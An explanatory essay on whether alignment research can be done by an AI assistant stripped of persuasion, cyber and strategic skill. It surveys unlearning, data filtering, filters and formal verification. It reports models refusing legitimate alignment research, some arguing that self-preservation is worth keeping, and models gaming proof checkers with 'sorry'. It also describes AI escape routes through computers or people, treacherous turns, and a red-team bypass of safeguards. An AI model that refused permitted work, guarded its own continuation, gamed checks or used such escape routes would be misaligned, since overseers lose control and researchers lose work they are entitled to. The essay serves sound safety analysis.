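# Which alignment research agendas need persuasion, cyber and strategic skill

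## The proposal and how an agenda's dependence is judged

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. An AI research assistant is a model that does part of that work, such as reading the literature, writing and running code, suggesting experiments, and drafting and checking proofs. One proposal for using such assistants safely is to create a "reduced assistant" by removing three skills before use (persuading people, attacking computer systems and outmanoeuvring opponents) while leaving its research skill intact.

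How useful a reduced assistant would be depends on what it has to do. Alignment research consists of several lines of work, called agendas, which differ more than their shared name suggests. For example, drafting a treaty involves far more persuasion than proving a theorem about a neural network.

### Why take the skills out

People want AI to do alignment research mainly because AI development may outpace human researchers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Once an AI system matches a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory can run many copies of it on the computers used for training and have them work on the next generation of AI. Systems with severe risks might then soon follow systems with moderate ones, leaving safety research at human speed little time to catch up. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview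 of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, likewise counts help with later alignment research among the main ways a first safe system could reduce the danger from its successors.

The assistant may have the same faults that the research is about. Bengio and colleagues think it is particularly dangerous to build even smarter AI using agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals on their own. They prefer a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They also describe a narrow AI, closer to the reduced assistant, whose makers choose its field so that it gains no expertise in persuasion or hacking. They argue that such a system could be superhuman in its field and still be unable to escape human control by itself.

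A model running on someone else's computer has two ways to escape. It can go through the computer, which takes cyber skill, or through the people who operate it, which takes persuasion. If it meets resistance, it also needs strategic skill to anticipate what its opponents will do. Without these skills, a model with bad goals has few ways to act on those goals.

Persuasion skill is the ability to change what people believe or do by modelling how they will react. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a person's trust and then, when that person is choosing between two actions, nudges them towards the one its plan requires. An honest use of the same skill is working out why a reviewer keeps misreading a proof and explaining the proof so that the reviewer can follow it. Both rely on a human model, an AI's internal account of how people think, judge and react.

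Cyber skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A rogue AI could use it to copy itself onto machines across the internet, making it hard to switch off, or to seize the computer it runs on and give itself rewards. But cyber skill can also improve security, because an owner who learns of a flaw can repair it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems have found unknown flaws in widely used software.

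Strategic skill is the ability to anticipate and outmanoeuvre other agents. The standard example of its harmful use is the "treacherous turn", in which a system weaker than its operators behaves well until it is strong enough to defy them. A regulator needs the same skill to predict, before a rule takes effect, how companies will evade it.

Strategic skill has no sharp definition, and the choice of definition affects which agendas depend on it. A narrow definition covers only reasoning against an opponent, while a broad one adds all long-range planning. One reason to use the broad definition is that Bengio and colleagues expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be long and complex, and they list short planning horizons among the possible safeguards. But research programmes also need long-range planning. An assistant without it could run an experiment that somebody gave it, but could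 hardly decide which ten experiments to run this year. Under the broad definition, an assistant without strategic skill would therefore be less useful to every agenda.

These skills have appeared together on lists of dangerous abilities for over a decade. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take over: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Technology research is listed separately, so on Bostrom's scheme an AI could, at least in principle, have it without the social and hacking skills. The summary adds that an AI with strong AI research skills might build the social skills it lacks.

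That possibility is awkward for the proposal because alignment assistants are good at AI research. Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this worry, that a narrow AI might create a more capable version of itself or that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude. Removing the three skills from an assistant limits what it can do on its own but not what it can build, so anyone who relies on the removal still has to watch the code the assistant writes for training other models.

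### STEM AI

Hubinger examined a more drastic version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) to confirm that the model reasons only about these problems. Unlike a reduced assistant, which merely has poor social skills, a STEM AI would have no model of humans at all. Hubinger argues that this would make it far less able to trick anyone.

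Hubinger puts each of his eleven proposals to the same four tests, and STEM AI's results are mixed. One test is whether a model that fully achieved its training objective would be safe. He thinks it probably would not be, because in the limit the best STEM AIs would acquire instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, that set them against people. The hope is that training never produces such a model. That is the subject of another test, and the sandbox is not enough to pass it, because a model that considers only what is inside its sandbox can still create other models that consider what lies outside. Hubinger suggests that developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search looks no further than the immediate task. He is undecided on the cost of training, since nobody knew in 2020 how hard scientific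 problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics.

The remaining test is usefulness, which Hubinger calls one of the biggest sticking points. STEM AI has good economic prospects, because problems such as protein folding are valuable and don't involve people. But it is poorly suited to helping align the next AI. Hubinger writes that it is the only one of the eleven proposals that "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, and aligning AI with humans requires thinking about them. It could also make matters worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. The only remedy he suggests is to use STEM AI to develop tools that might help alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software), and he is unsure that this would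 work.

Hubinger's verdict probably does not carry over in full to reduced assistants. If it did, there would be nothing left to compare. A reduced assistant lacks the skill to influence people, but it may still know that they exist and have preferences. Hubinger also treats alignment work as a single block, although a good part of it is mathematics or engineering on neural networks and does not involve people. His argument is stronger the more an agenda consists of thinking about people, and agendas differ in how much they do.

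### Scoping

STEM AI never learns about people, whereas *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) starts from language models that have already learned too much. The post, by the researcher Stephen Casper, argues that a model for high-stakes use should know only what its task requires. Passive scoping leaves a model incapable of anything except its task, while active scoping removes a list of particular abilities and keeps the rest. STEM AI is an extreme case of passive scoping. A reduced assistant comes from active scoping, which preserves more of the model's usefulness but protects only against the dangers that somebody thought to list.

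The reason to remove an ability, rather than train the model to decline to use it, is that trained refusals are shallow. By the end of 2023, users had found many ways to get around leading language models' safety training with prompts, and as few as ten further training examples could undo it. scasper likens ordinary fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text, to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in the model.

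It is unclear how cleanly a skill can be removed. The post distinguishes facts (the steps for making a weapon), tendencies (a habit of dishonesty) and skills (being good at writing a certain kind of code). The proposal is meant to remove skills, but scasper knew of little work on editing them, though researchers had by then done a fair amount on facts and tendencies. Filtering the training data also has two problems. Models can probably learn harmful abilities from harmless-looking data, and a model trained on strictly filtered data may not be capable enough for the job.

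Two of scasper's standards for a good removal method bear directly on research assistants. The first is that a model should not be able to relearn the ability from documents it is given, and an assistant that reads papers will be given many. The second is that removal should spare neighbouring abilities, so a model without the knowledge for bioterrorism should still pass a school biology exam. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, raises the equivalent problem for deceit, since recognising lies and telling them are separate skills that overlap. He found it hard to see how filtering training data could weaken a model's ability to lie and reliably spare its ability to recognise lies, though he thought some forgetting techniques might do it. Much alignment research consists of recognising deceit, so damage to that ability could do more harm than the loss of persuasion itself. Developers have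 since given the idea a first trial by releasing models with less cyber skill than they could have had.

### Physics and sales

The earlier work most relevant to differences between agendas is *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the transcript of a conversation between Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. They discussed whether the field should work harder on AI that does not model people.

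Garrabrant was returning to an argument he and Kumar had made two years earlier in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). They held that a system that models people accurately is only a short step, perhaps one bug, from a system that manipulates them, and that people can audit a system more independently when it has no model of its auditors. They conceded that a system without human models might be hard to use. Even if it solved theorem proving or atomic-scale manufacturing, somebody would still have to use that to bring about a better future, and the system would have no model of what people consider better.

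By 2021 Garrabrant gave the most weight to oversight. He thought that twenty years of effort might teach researchers to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people, but he had no hope that they would learn to tell whether it is thinking about people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. He therefore thought it better to draw the line around all human modelling.

Shah agreed that some tasks encourage a system to model humans and that such modelling is close to manipulation, but he denied that the training method determines how much of it occurs. He proposed rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and claimed that the rating depends mainly on the task and much less on the source of feedback. For example, an AI for physics needs to know little about people even if people train it, while an AI for sales needs to know a lot about them however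 it is trained.

Garrabrant objected that when overseers comment on how a system reasons, and not only on its answers, they give it information about themselves whatever the task. Shah provisionally accepted the point and said he had at first claimed too much. He guessed that comments on reasoning might multiply the information about humans tenfold for physics, a number he said he had made up, and would add about 1% for sales or marketing.

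The corrected claim, that the task sets a minimum of human modelling and the training method adds to it, is still useful. If it is right, we can place each alignment agenda's tasks on a range from physics, which needs little human modelling, to sales, which needs a lot, and expect agendas to differ. But neither man tested the claim, and it rests on two clear cases at opposite ends of that range. Kumar and Garrabrant had already pointed out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them.

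Neither was confident that AI without human models would be enough to get the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Shah thought a plan in which humans oversee the AI's reasoning was more than a hundred times more likely to work. He also thought leaving out human models protects better against somewhat superhuman systems than against vastly superhuman ones, which could learn about people quickly once they had a reason to. This limit matters less for research assistants, whose hardest work comes before vastly superhuman systems exist.

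An audience member asked where decision theory belongs, since an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack its operators without knowing they are human. Garrabrant said that reasoning about agents already scared him, though less than reasoning about people, and Shah agreed that anyone taking this path would probably want to exclude reasoning about agents too. Strategic skill is listed separately from persuasion for much the same reason.

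### Six agendas

The comparison covers six agendas.

- Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a program or a neural network meets a written specification.
- Mechanistic interpretability takes a trained network apart to find out which internal components compute what, and belongs here with other experiments that train or alter models to see how they behave.
- The conceptual theory of agents asks what goals, decisions and agency are, and looks for mathematics that describes them.
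- Debate and its relatives train AI on the verdicts of human judges, and give the judges AI help with questions that they could not settle alone.
- Threat modelling works out how an AI system could cause serious harm, and tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a given system could do it.
- Governance research studies the laws, institutions and agreements under which people build and use AI.

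*Thoughts on Human Models* contains a rough sorting of this kind. It lists debate and value learning as approaches with human models built in, and containment, impact measures (ways of penalising an AI's side effects) and some systems with formal specifications as approaches without them. But Kumar and Garrabrant sorted by what the finished AI would contain, which can differ from what an assistant must contain to help with the research. For example, a mathematician can prove a theorem about a debate procedure without being good at debating.

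### What counts as dependence

An agenda's dependence is how far its work needs a skill that the assistant no longer has. A project can "need" persuasion or cyber skill in several senses, which are often confused. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a new model can talk volunteers into giving money away. The model under study, the subject model, must have persuasion skill, or there is nothing to measure. The assistant that designs the trial and analyses the results must know about persuasion, including what earlier trials found, what counts as a change of mind, and which tricks to look for. It would need to be persuasive itself only if, say, the researchers asked it to write the most convincing appeal it could as a benchmark for the subject model.

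Only knowledge about a skill and the assistant's own skill count towards an agenda's dependence. A subject model's skill does not count, because the proposal does not change subject models. Knowledge counts because removing the skill may well remove it too. As Dearnaley comments about deceit, the basic facts about how it works help people spot it as well as practise it. He suggests giving a model such sensitive information from an outside store when a task needs it and someone has authorised it. This could meet a need for knowledge but would help less with a need for skill.

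The score leaves out the model being studied. This is reasonable for measuring which skills the assistant itself must have, but it doesn't measure whether the two models are safe in the same laboratory. An assistant that runs experiments on a hacking model could ask that model to hack. Bengio and colleagues' worry about agents with complementary skills closely fits this arrangement.

Each agenda gets a score from 0 to 3 for each of the three skills.

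| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The work does not need the skill |
| 1 | The skill helps, but the work can go on without it |
| 2 | One stage of the work needs the skill |
| 3 | The work needs the skill throughout |

The stages are choosing the question, doing the work, checking it and getting it adopted. Three tasks from outside alignment illustrate the persuasion scale. Predicting a protein's shape scores 0, because a laboratory can compare the prediction with the real molecule. Designing a transit system for a new city scores 2, because engineers can do their work without persuading anyone, but a council then has to approve the plan. A sales campaign scores 3.

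How much advocacy a result needs at the adoption stage depends largely on its checkability, which is how easily others can confirm it by experiment or formal proof without trusting its author. A result that anyone can check needs less advocacy, but even a correct theorem has no effect if nobody reads it. The scale has no separate score for an agenda that needs a skill at two of the four stages, so we give it the adjacent score that better fits its daily work. We found no published ranking of alignment agendas by these skills, so the scores are our own judgements, and a reader who has worked on an agenda may reasonably raise or lower one of its scores.

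### From dependence to speed

The speed-up from an assistant is the research output per researcher with it, divided by the output without it. Suppose that a project used to take a year. People keep a share d of the work and do it at the old pace, because the assistant cannot do it or nobody will let it. The remaining share, 1 − d, goes s times as fast. The project now takes d + (1 − d)/s years, so the speed-up is

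S = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/s)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. With d = 0.3 and s = 10, the human share takes 0.3 of a year and the rest takes 0.07, for a total of 0.37 of a year and a speed-up of 2.7. Raising s to 100 increases the speed-up only to about 3.26, and no value of s can raise it past 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Lowering d to 0.2 while s stays at 10 gives about 3.6, which is more than any increase in s could achieve with d at 0.3.

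Removing a skill raises d, because people have to take back the work the assistant can no longer do. The effect on the speed-up depends on how high d already was. If a full assistant could handle an entire agenda, d is 0 and, with s at 10, the speed-up is 10. Returning a tenth of the work to people reduces it to about 5.3. If people already did half the work, taking back another tenth of the total reduces the speed-up from about 1.8 to 1.6. The proportional loss is therefore largest for agendas that AI could otherwise automate almost completely, provided that they need the skill at all.

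The dependence score cannot stand in for d, because a score of 2 may mark a stage that takes an afternoon or one that takes half the project. The formula also holds only if people can do the returned work at their old pace. Where they cannot, as with a software flaw that only a machine would find, the project stops at that step. Time spent checking the assistant's output also counts toward d. If researchers spend less time checking a reduced assistant because they have less reason to fear manipulation, the removal could lower d at the checking stage while raising it at the others.

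## What models with cyber skills left out or blocked can still do

The existing models closest to a reduced assistant are those with weaker or blocked cyber skill and those kept from learning about biological weapons. Developers have made them by leaving hacking out of the training exercises, deleting dangerous documents from the training text, or putting a filter between users and the model. A filter leaves the whole skill available to anyone who gets past it.

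### Cyber skill without cyber training

While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber skill, meaning to lower it more than its other skills. Anthropic had recently built a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and had let only a small number of organisations use it because of its hacking ability. The company described Opus 4.7 as weaker at cyber than Mythos Preview and notably better at advanced software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The comparison with Mythos Preview is weak evidence that the reduction worked, because Opus 4.7 was less capable in general and would probably have been weaker at cyber anyway.

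More data is available for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July. According to its *System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvement. The natural comparison is Mythos 5, which is better at hacking and which Anthropic released to a small group of users in June.

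The figures the press reported come from OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test that uses 228 open-source software projects. The model receives one of about 830 entry points into fully patched programs, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into a working attack. Scores run from 0.2 for making the program crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 reached 1.0 on only 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. Both are tiny shares of 830, so this test alone would be weak evidence of a gap in writing exploits. Other tests in the card show the same gap with larger numbers.

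| Cyber test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, the models start from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for all these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do without the limits that customers face.

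Leaving out cyber training may hold a model below the cyber skill it could have reached, but that skill still rises as the model gets better at programming. Quartz reports that Anthropic withheld cyber training from both Opus 5 and the model before it, Opus 4.8. The table shows that Opus 5 still succeeded on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 and wrote six times as many Firefox exploits.

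The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It ran early versions of Opus 5 through simulated attacks on computer networks and told Anthropic that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. UK AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it was already inside, though the simulations had no human defenders fighting back. These results suggest that Opus 5's cyber skills were only slightly reduced. In September, however, Anthropic reported that its best model, Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

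Opus 5's research skill held up well. The card gives results for all three models on a set of AI research tasks.

| AI research task | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program (a kernel) | 372× | 449× | 431× |
| Speeding up language-model training, easy version | 50.7× | 68.5× | 69.6× |
| The same, hard version | no result | 14.2× | 8.4× |
| Training a four-legged robot, score | 24.7 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
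| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 70.4% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.68 | 4.51 |

Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 on three rows of the table and loses on three, one of them narrowly. For coding, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 79.2% against Fable 5's 80% on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of problems from real software projects, and 68.8% against 69.7% on DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks. Anthropic concludes the two models are comparable at AI research. But every task in the table ends in a number a computer can check, and most of them are engineering. Anthropic says that AI speeds up its own work mainly in carrying out engineering and much less in research judgement, and that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its researchers. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well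 Opus 5 would do at threat modelling or at working out what agency is.

We can't tell from comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 whether leaving out cyber training weakens research skill, because the two models may well differ in size and in much of their training. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5. A controlled test would train two models on the same data with the same computing power, and give cyber tasks to only one of them.

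The gap in exploits could also have a cause unrelated to cyber training. Anthropic asked both models to plan a protein-design project on their own, with 24 hours and $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 designs without ranking them and the other produced none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Turning a flaw into an exploit is also long, open-ended work, so a model with this habit might fail at it however much cyber training it had. The similar research scores don't rule out that leaving out the cyber tasks reduced Opus 5's research skill, since another difference between the models may have made up for it.

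### Knowledge filtered out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did run a controlled comparison, but on much smaller models and a different danger. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. The main difference between the models was whether that text included documents related to biological threats.

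Another language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the strict version, the team deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In a milder version, a second model reread the flagged documents from the final phase, and the team deleted only those it judged dangerous, which made up 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

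The filtered models knew much less about biological threats. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not measurably decline. They resisted relearning the missing biology even when the team trained them on some 300 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training broke down with less than a tenth as much of this retraining.

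When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. Filtering alone therefore fails Casper's own standard on relearning from documents, which is a serious gap in a research assistant. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, closed the gap, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried worked when they combined such passages with further training. They also see a use for the weakness. A company that runs the model on its own computers could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users, much as Dearnaley proposed for knowledge about deceit.

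In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried something similar with knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the dangerous documents and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point lead over chance. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. The effect was modest, and the model knew little about the subject even without filtering.

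Chen and colleagues also found that filtering can go wrong. When they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology. One classifier was the best at recognising dangerous documents in a trial on artificial examples, but it didn't help on real data. When they used it as a second stage, the filter slightly raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. A developer may discover such a failure only after fully training the model.

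Neither team tried to remove cyber, persuasion or strategic skill, which are probably harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of its training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Persuasion seems more like a tendency, because a model can learn it from advertisements, novels, reviews and ordinary arguments, and filtering out all of those would not leave a usable language model. Examples of strategy are just as widespread. Cyber skill probably falls in between. Detailed accounts of attacks make up a small part of the training text, but Opus 5's results suggest that a model can do well on cyber tasks using mostly general programming skill.

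Chen and colleagues suggest extending the filtering to AI papers that describe how a model could scheme, deceive or sabotage, so that models are less able and less inclined to do it. That may be sensible for a model that writes emails, but it would directly harm alignment research, because an alignment assistant would lose much of the literature of its own field.

### Cyber skill behind a filter

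In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it says are the same underlying model. The public received Fable 5, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into another model, they pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic manager admits that the company set the filters cautiously at first and that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to Opus 4.8.

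According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. That figure is an average over all customers, and the filters flag demanding technical work more often. Anthropic ran Fable 5 and Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks that emphasizes science and engineering, including formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics chips. The filters flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, affecting 26% of its attempts, and 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of its attempts.

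Fable 5 scored 33.7% on the benchmark, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. By a rough calculation, the filters could explain more than half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The calculation assumes that Fable 5 would have matched Opus 5 without the filters, and that in the 26% of attempts with flagged calls it did only as well as Opus 4.8 does on average. Under those assumptions, Fable 5 would have scored about 38%. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than the rest.

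Opus 5 triggers fewer blocks mainly because Anthropic narrowed what the filters cover. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers do to protect their own software. The filters still block it from looking for flaws in compiled programs, writing exploits and carrying out penetration tests (trial attacks that the owner has agreed to). SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. So even when the most dangerous tasks stay blocked, how much a filter hinders researchers depends heavily on which related tasks it also blocks.

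A weaker AI handles blocked requests, whereas work that needs a removed skill would go back to a person. The loss of speed from blocking is therefore probably smaller than the share of blocked calls suggests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved slightly worse on several measures with the fallback to Opus 4.8 than without it, because Opus 4.8 is less well behaved. Anthropic still considers the fallback safer, since Opus 4.8 can do less harm.

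Blocking a skill also leaves it in the model, where anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Opus 5's safeguards, spent about 100 hours and got the model to complete one of the forbidden test tasks. Its method was specific to that task and probably would not work on others.

Developers lift the blocks for some approved users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders apply to use Opus 5 to find and confirm flaws, and lets companies apply to use it for penetration tests. Axios describes a similar scheme at OpenAI, which gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. Access can also stop suddenly. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic temporarily took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration objected to foreign nationals using them.

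Another of Fable 5's restrictions covered work much closer to alignment research. At launch, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, for example with the software for their initial training or the design of AI chips. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the request, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining the model, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

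Researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy so that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

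For a researcher, the notice may matter more than the weaker answer. Researchers who know that Opus 4.8 wrote the training code can check that step again. Under a silent limit, an experiment might fail because the idea was wrong or because the assistant's help was limited, and nobody could tell which. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring either, because alignment researchers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers. A team that trains models to study how deception arises may need much the same software as a company that trains commercial models, and a filter that checks only the code would be poor at distinguishing them.

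### Refusals that depend on the purpose of the research

Models also refuse to do research when no filter is involved. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants would sabotage safety research. They simulated a coding assistant working inside Anthropic, with a second AI playing the user and the computer. The assistant had to monitor, change or improve a subject model. They varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the subject model was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone.

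Tests of four models found no sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Their refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. They refused much more often when it aimed to make a model less protective of itself, make it less quick to report people to the authorities, or change its values than when it aimed to improve a model's mathematics or fix its errors with tools. Whether the assistant was working on itself made no overall difference. In some refusals, the model argued that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

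The simulation probably exaggerates how often a typical safety researcher would encounter such refusals. Souly and colleagues chose the sensitive purposes because earlier versions of the models had reacted to them, and the AI playing the user sometimes made harmless tasks sound sinister. But they also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text because the text described their test scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. It complied after a researcher wrote a page explaining why the work was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

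These models were not missing the relevant skills, because an explanation was enough to overcome their refusals. The refusals do show that a restriction can block some research topics and not others. Here, they affected attempts to make AI easier to control, which is a major aim of alignment research, while the models mostly helped with work that would improve any commercial model.

The pattern did not last into UK AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in which pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused across 297 scenarios. UK AISI later counted partial refusals too, and reported rates to Anthropic of 18.1% for Opus 4.7, 11.1% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 never refused outright. When asked, all the models could tell these tests from real use, so they may behave differently in a real laboratory. UK AISI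 ran the later tests without Anthropic's filters, so safety researchers using the public version of Opus 5 may face blocked calls as well as partial refusals.

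## Formal verification

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests only sample the program's behaviour. Of the six agendas, formal verification is closest to the abstract problems Hubinger had in mind for STEM AI, and an assistant that knows little about people could do most of the work. Deciding what to prove and what to assume, which has to happen before the proof, is harder for such an assistant.

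### A small program and its proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s starting with the ones digit, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [1, 0, 1] for 5. The value of a list is its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. The program must return a list that contains only 0s and 1s and whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values. If the specification left out the condition about 0s and 1s, the program could answer 3 + 5 with [8] and still count as correct.

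One program that meets the specification adds digit by digit, as children learn at school. At each place it takes the digits a and b and the carry c from the previous place, writes a digit s and carries c′, so that a + b + c = s + 2c′. The proof obligation, the statement to be proved, is that the program gives the right answer for lists of any length.

It is easiest to prove something slightly stronger, that the result always equals the two numbers plus the incoming carry. Suppose this holds for the remaining digits, whose values are R₁ and R₂. The value of the whole result is then

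s + 2(R₁ + R₂ + c′) = (s + 2c′) + 2R₁ + 2R₂ = (a + 2R₁) + (b + 2R₂) + c

The last expression is the first number plus the second plus the carry. When no digits remain, the program writes down the carry, which is also correct. Since the addition starts with a carry of 0, the result is the sum of the two numbers. In a language such as Lean, the author writes these steps as code, and a program checks that each one follows from what came before.

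### Guaranteed Safe AI

The addition program only returns a list, so a proof about it doesn't need to describe the rest of the world. An AI system that drives a car or gives medical advice has effects outside the computer, and a proof about those effects needs a mathematical description of the world they occur in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. David "davidad" Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues this approach.

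For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of rules that ranks avoiding collisions above staying in the lane. The world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather, and the people nearby. The car would also have monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system that takes over when they don't.

The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal tests at level 1 and automated attempts to make the system fail at levels 4 and 5. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

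### The checker and the person

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people don't have to understand the proof. They only have to trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code written by humans. The checker would reject a false proof however persuasively an assistant explained it, and would accept a correct proof with no explanation. Persuasion skill therefore makes no difference at this stage, provided that the checker works and the assistant can't tamper with it.

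The provision matters because models try to get around checkers. Lean has a "sorry" command that stands in for a missing proof, and other languages let a programmer assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues scanned their models' answers for such tricks and prevented the models from replacing a hard condition with one that is always true. An assistant with strong cyber skill might find subtler flaws in the checker, so removing that skill probably makes this stage a little safer.

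Dalrymple and colleagues propose an even more restricted assistant, whose only action is to add proved statements to a library. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, and would learn to communicate with people only about those subjects. They think it could do much of the specialised labour that now makes verification expensive, at close to expert level, without raising serious safety concerns.

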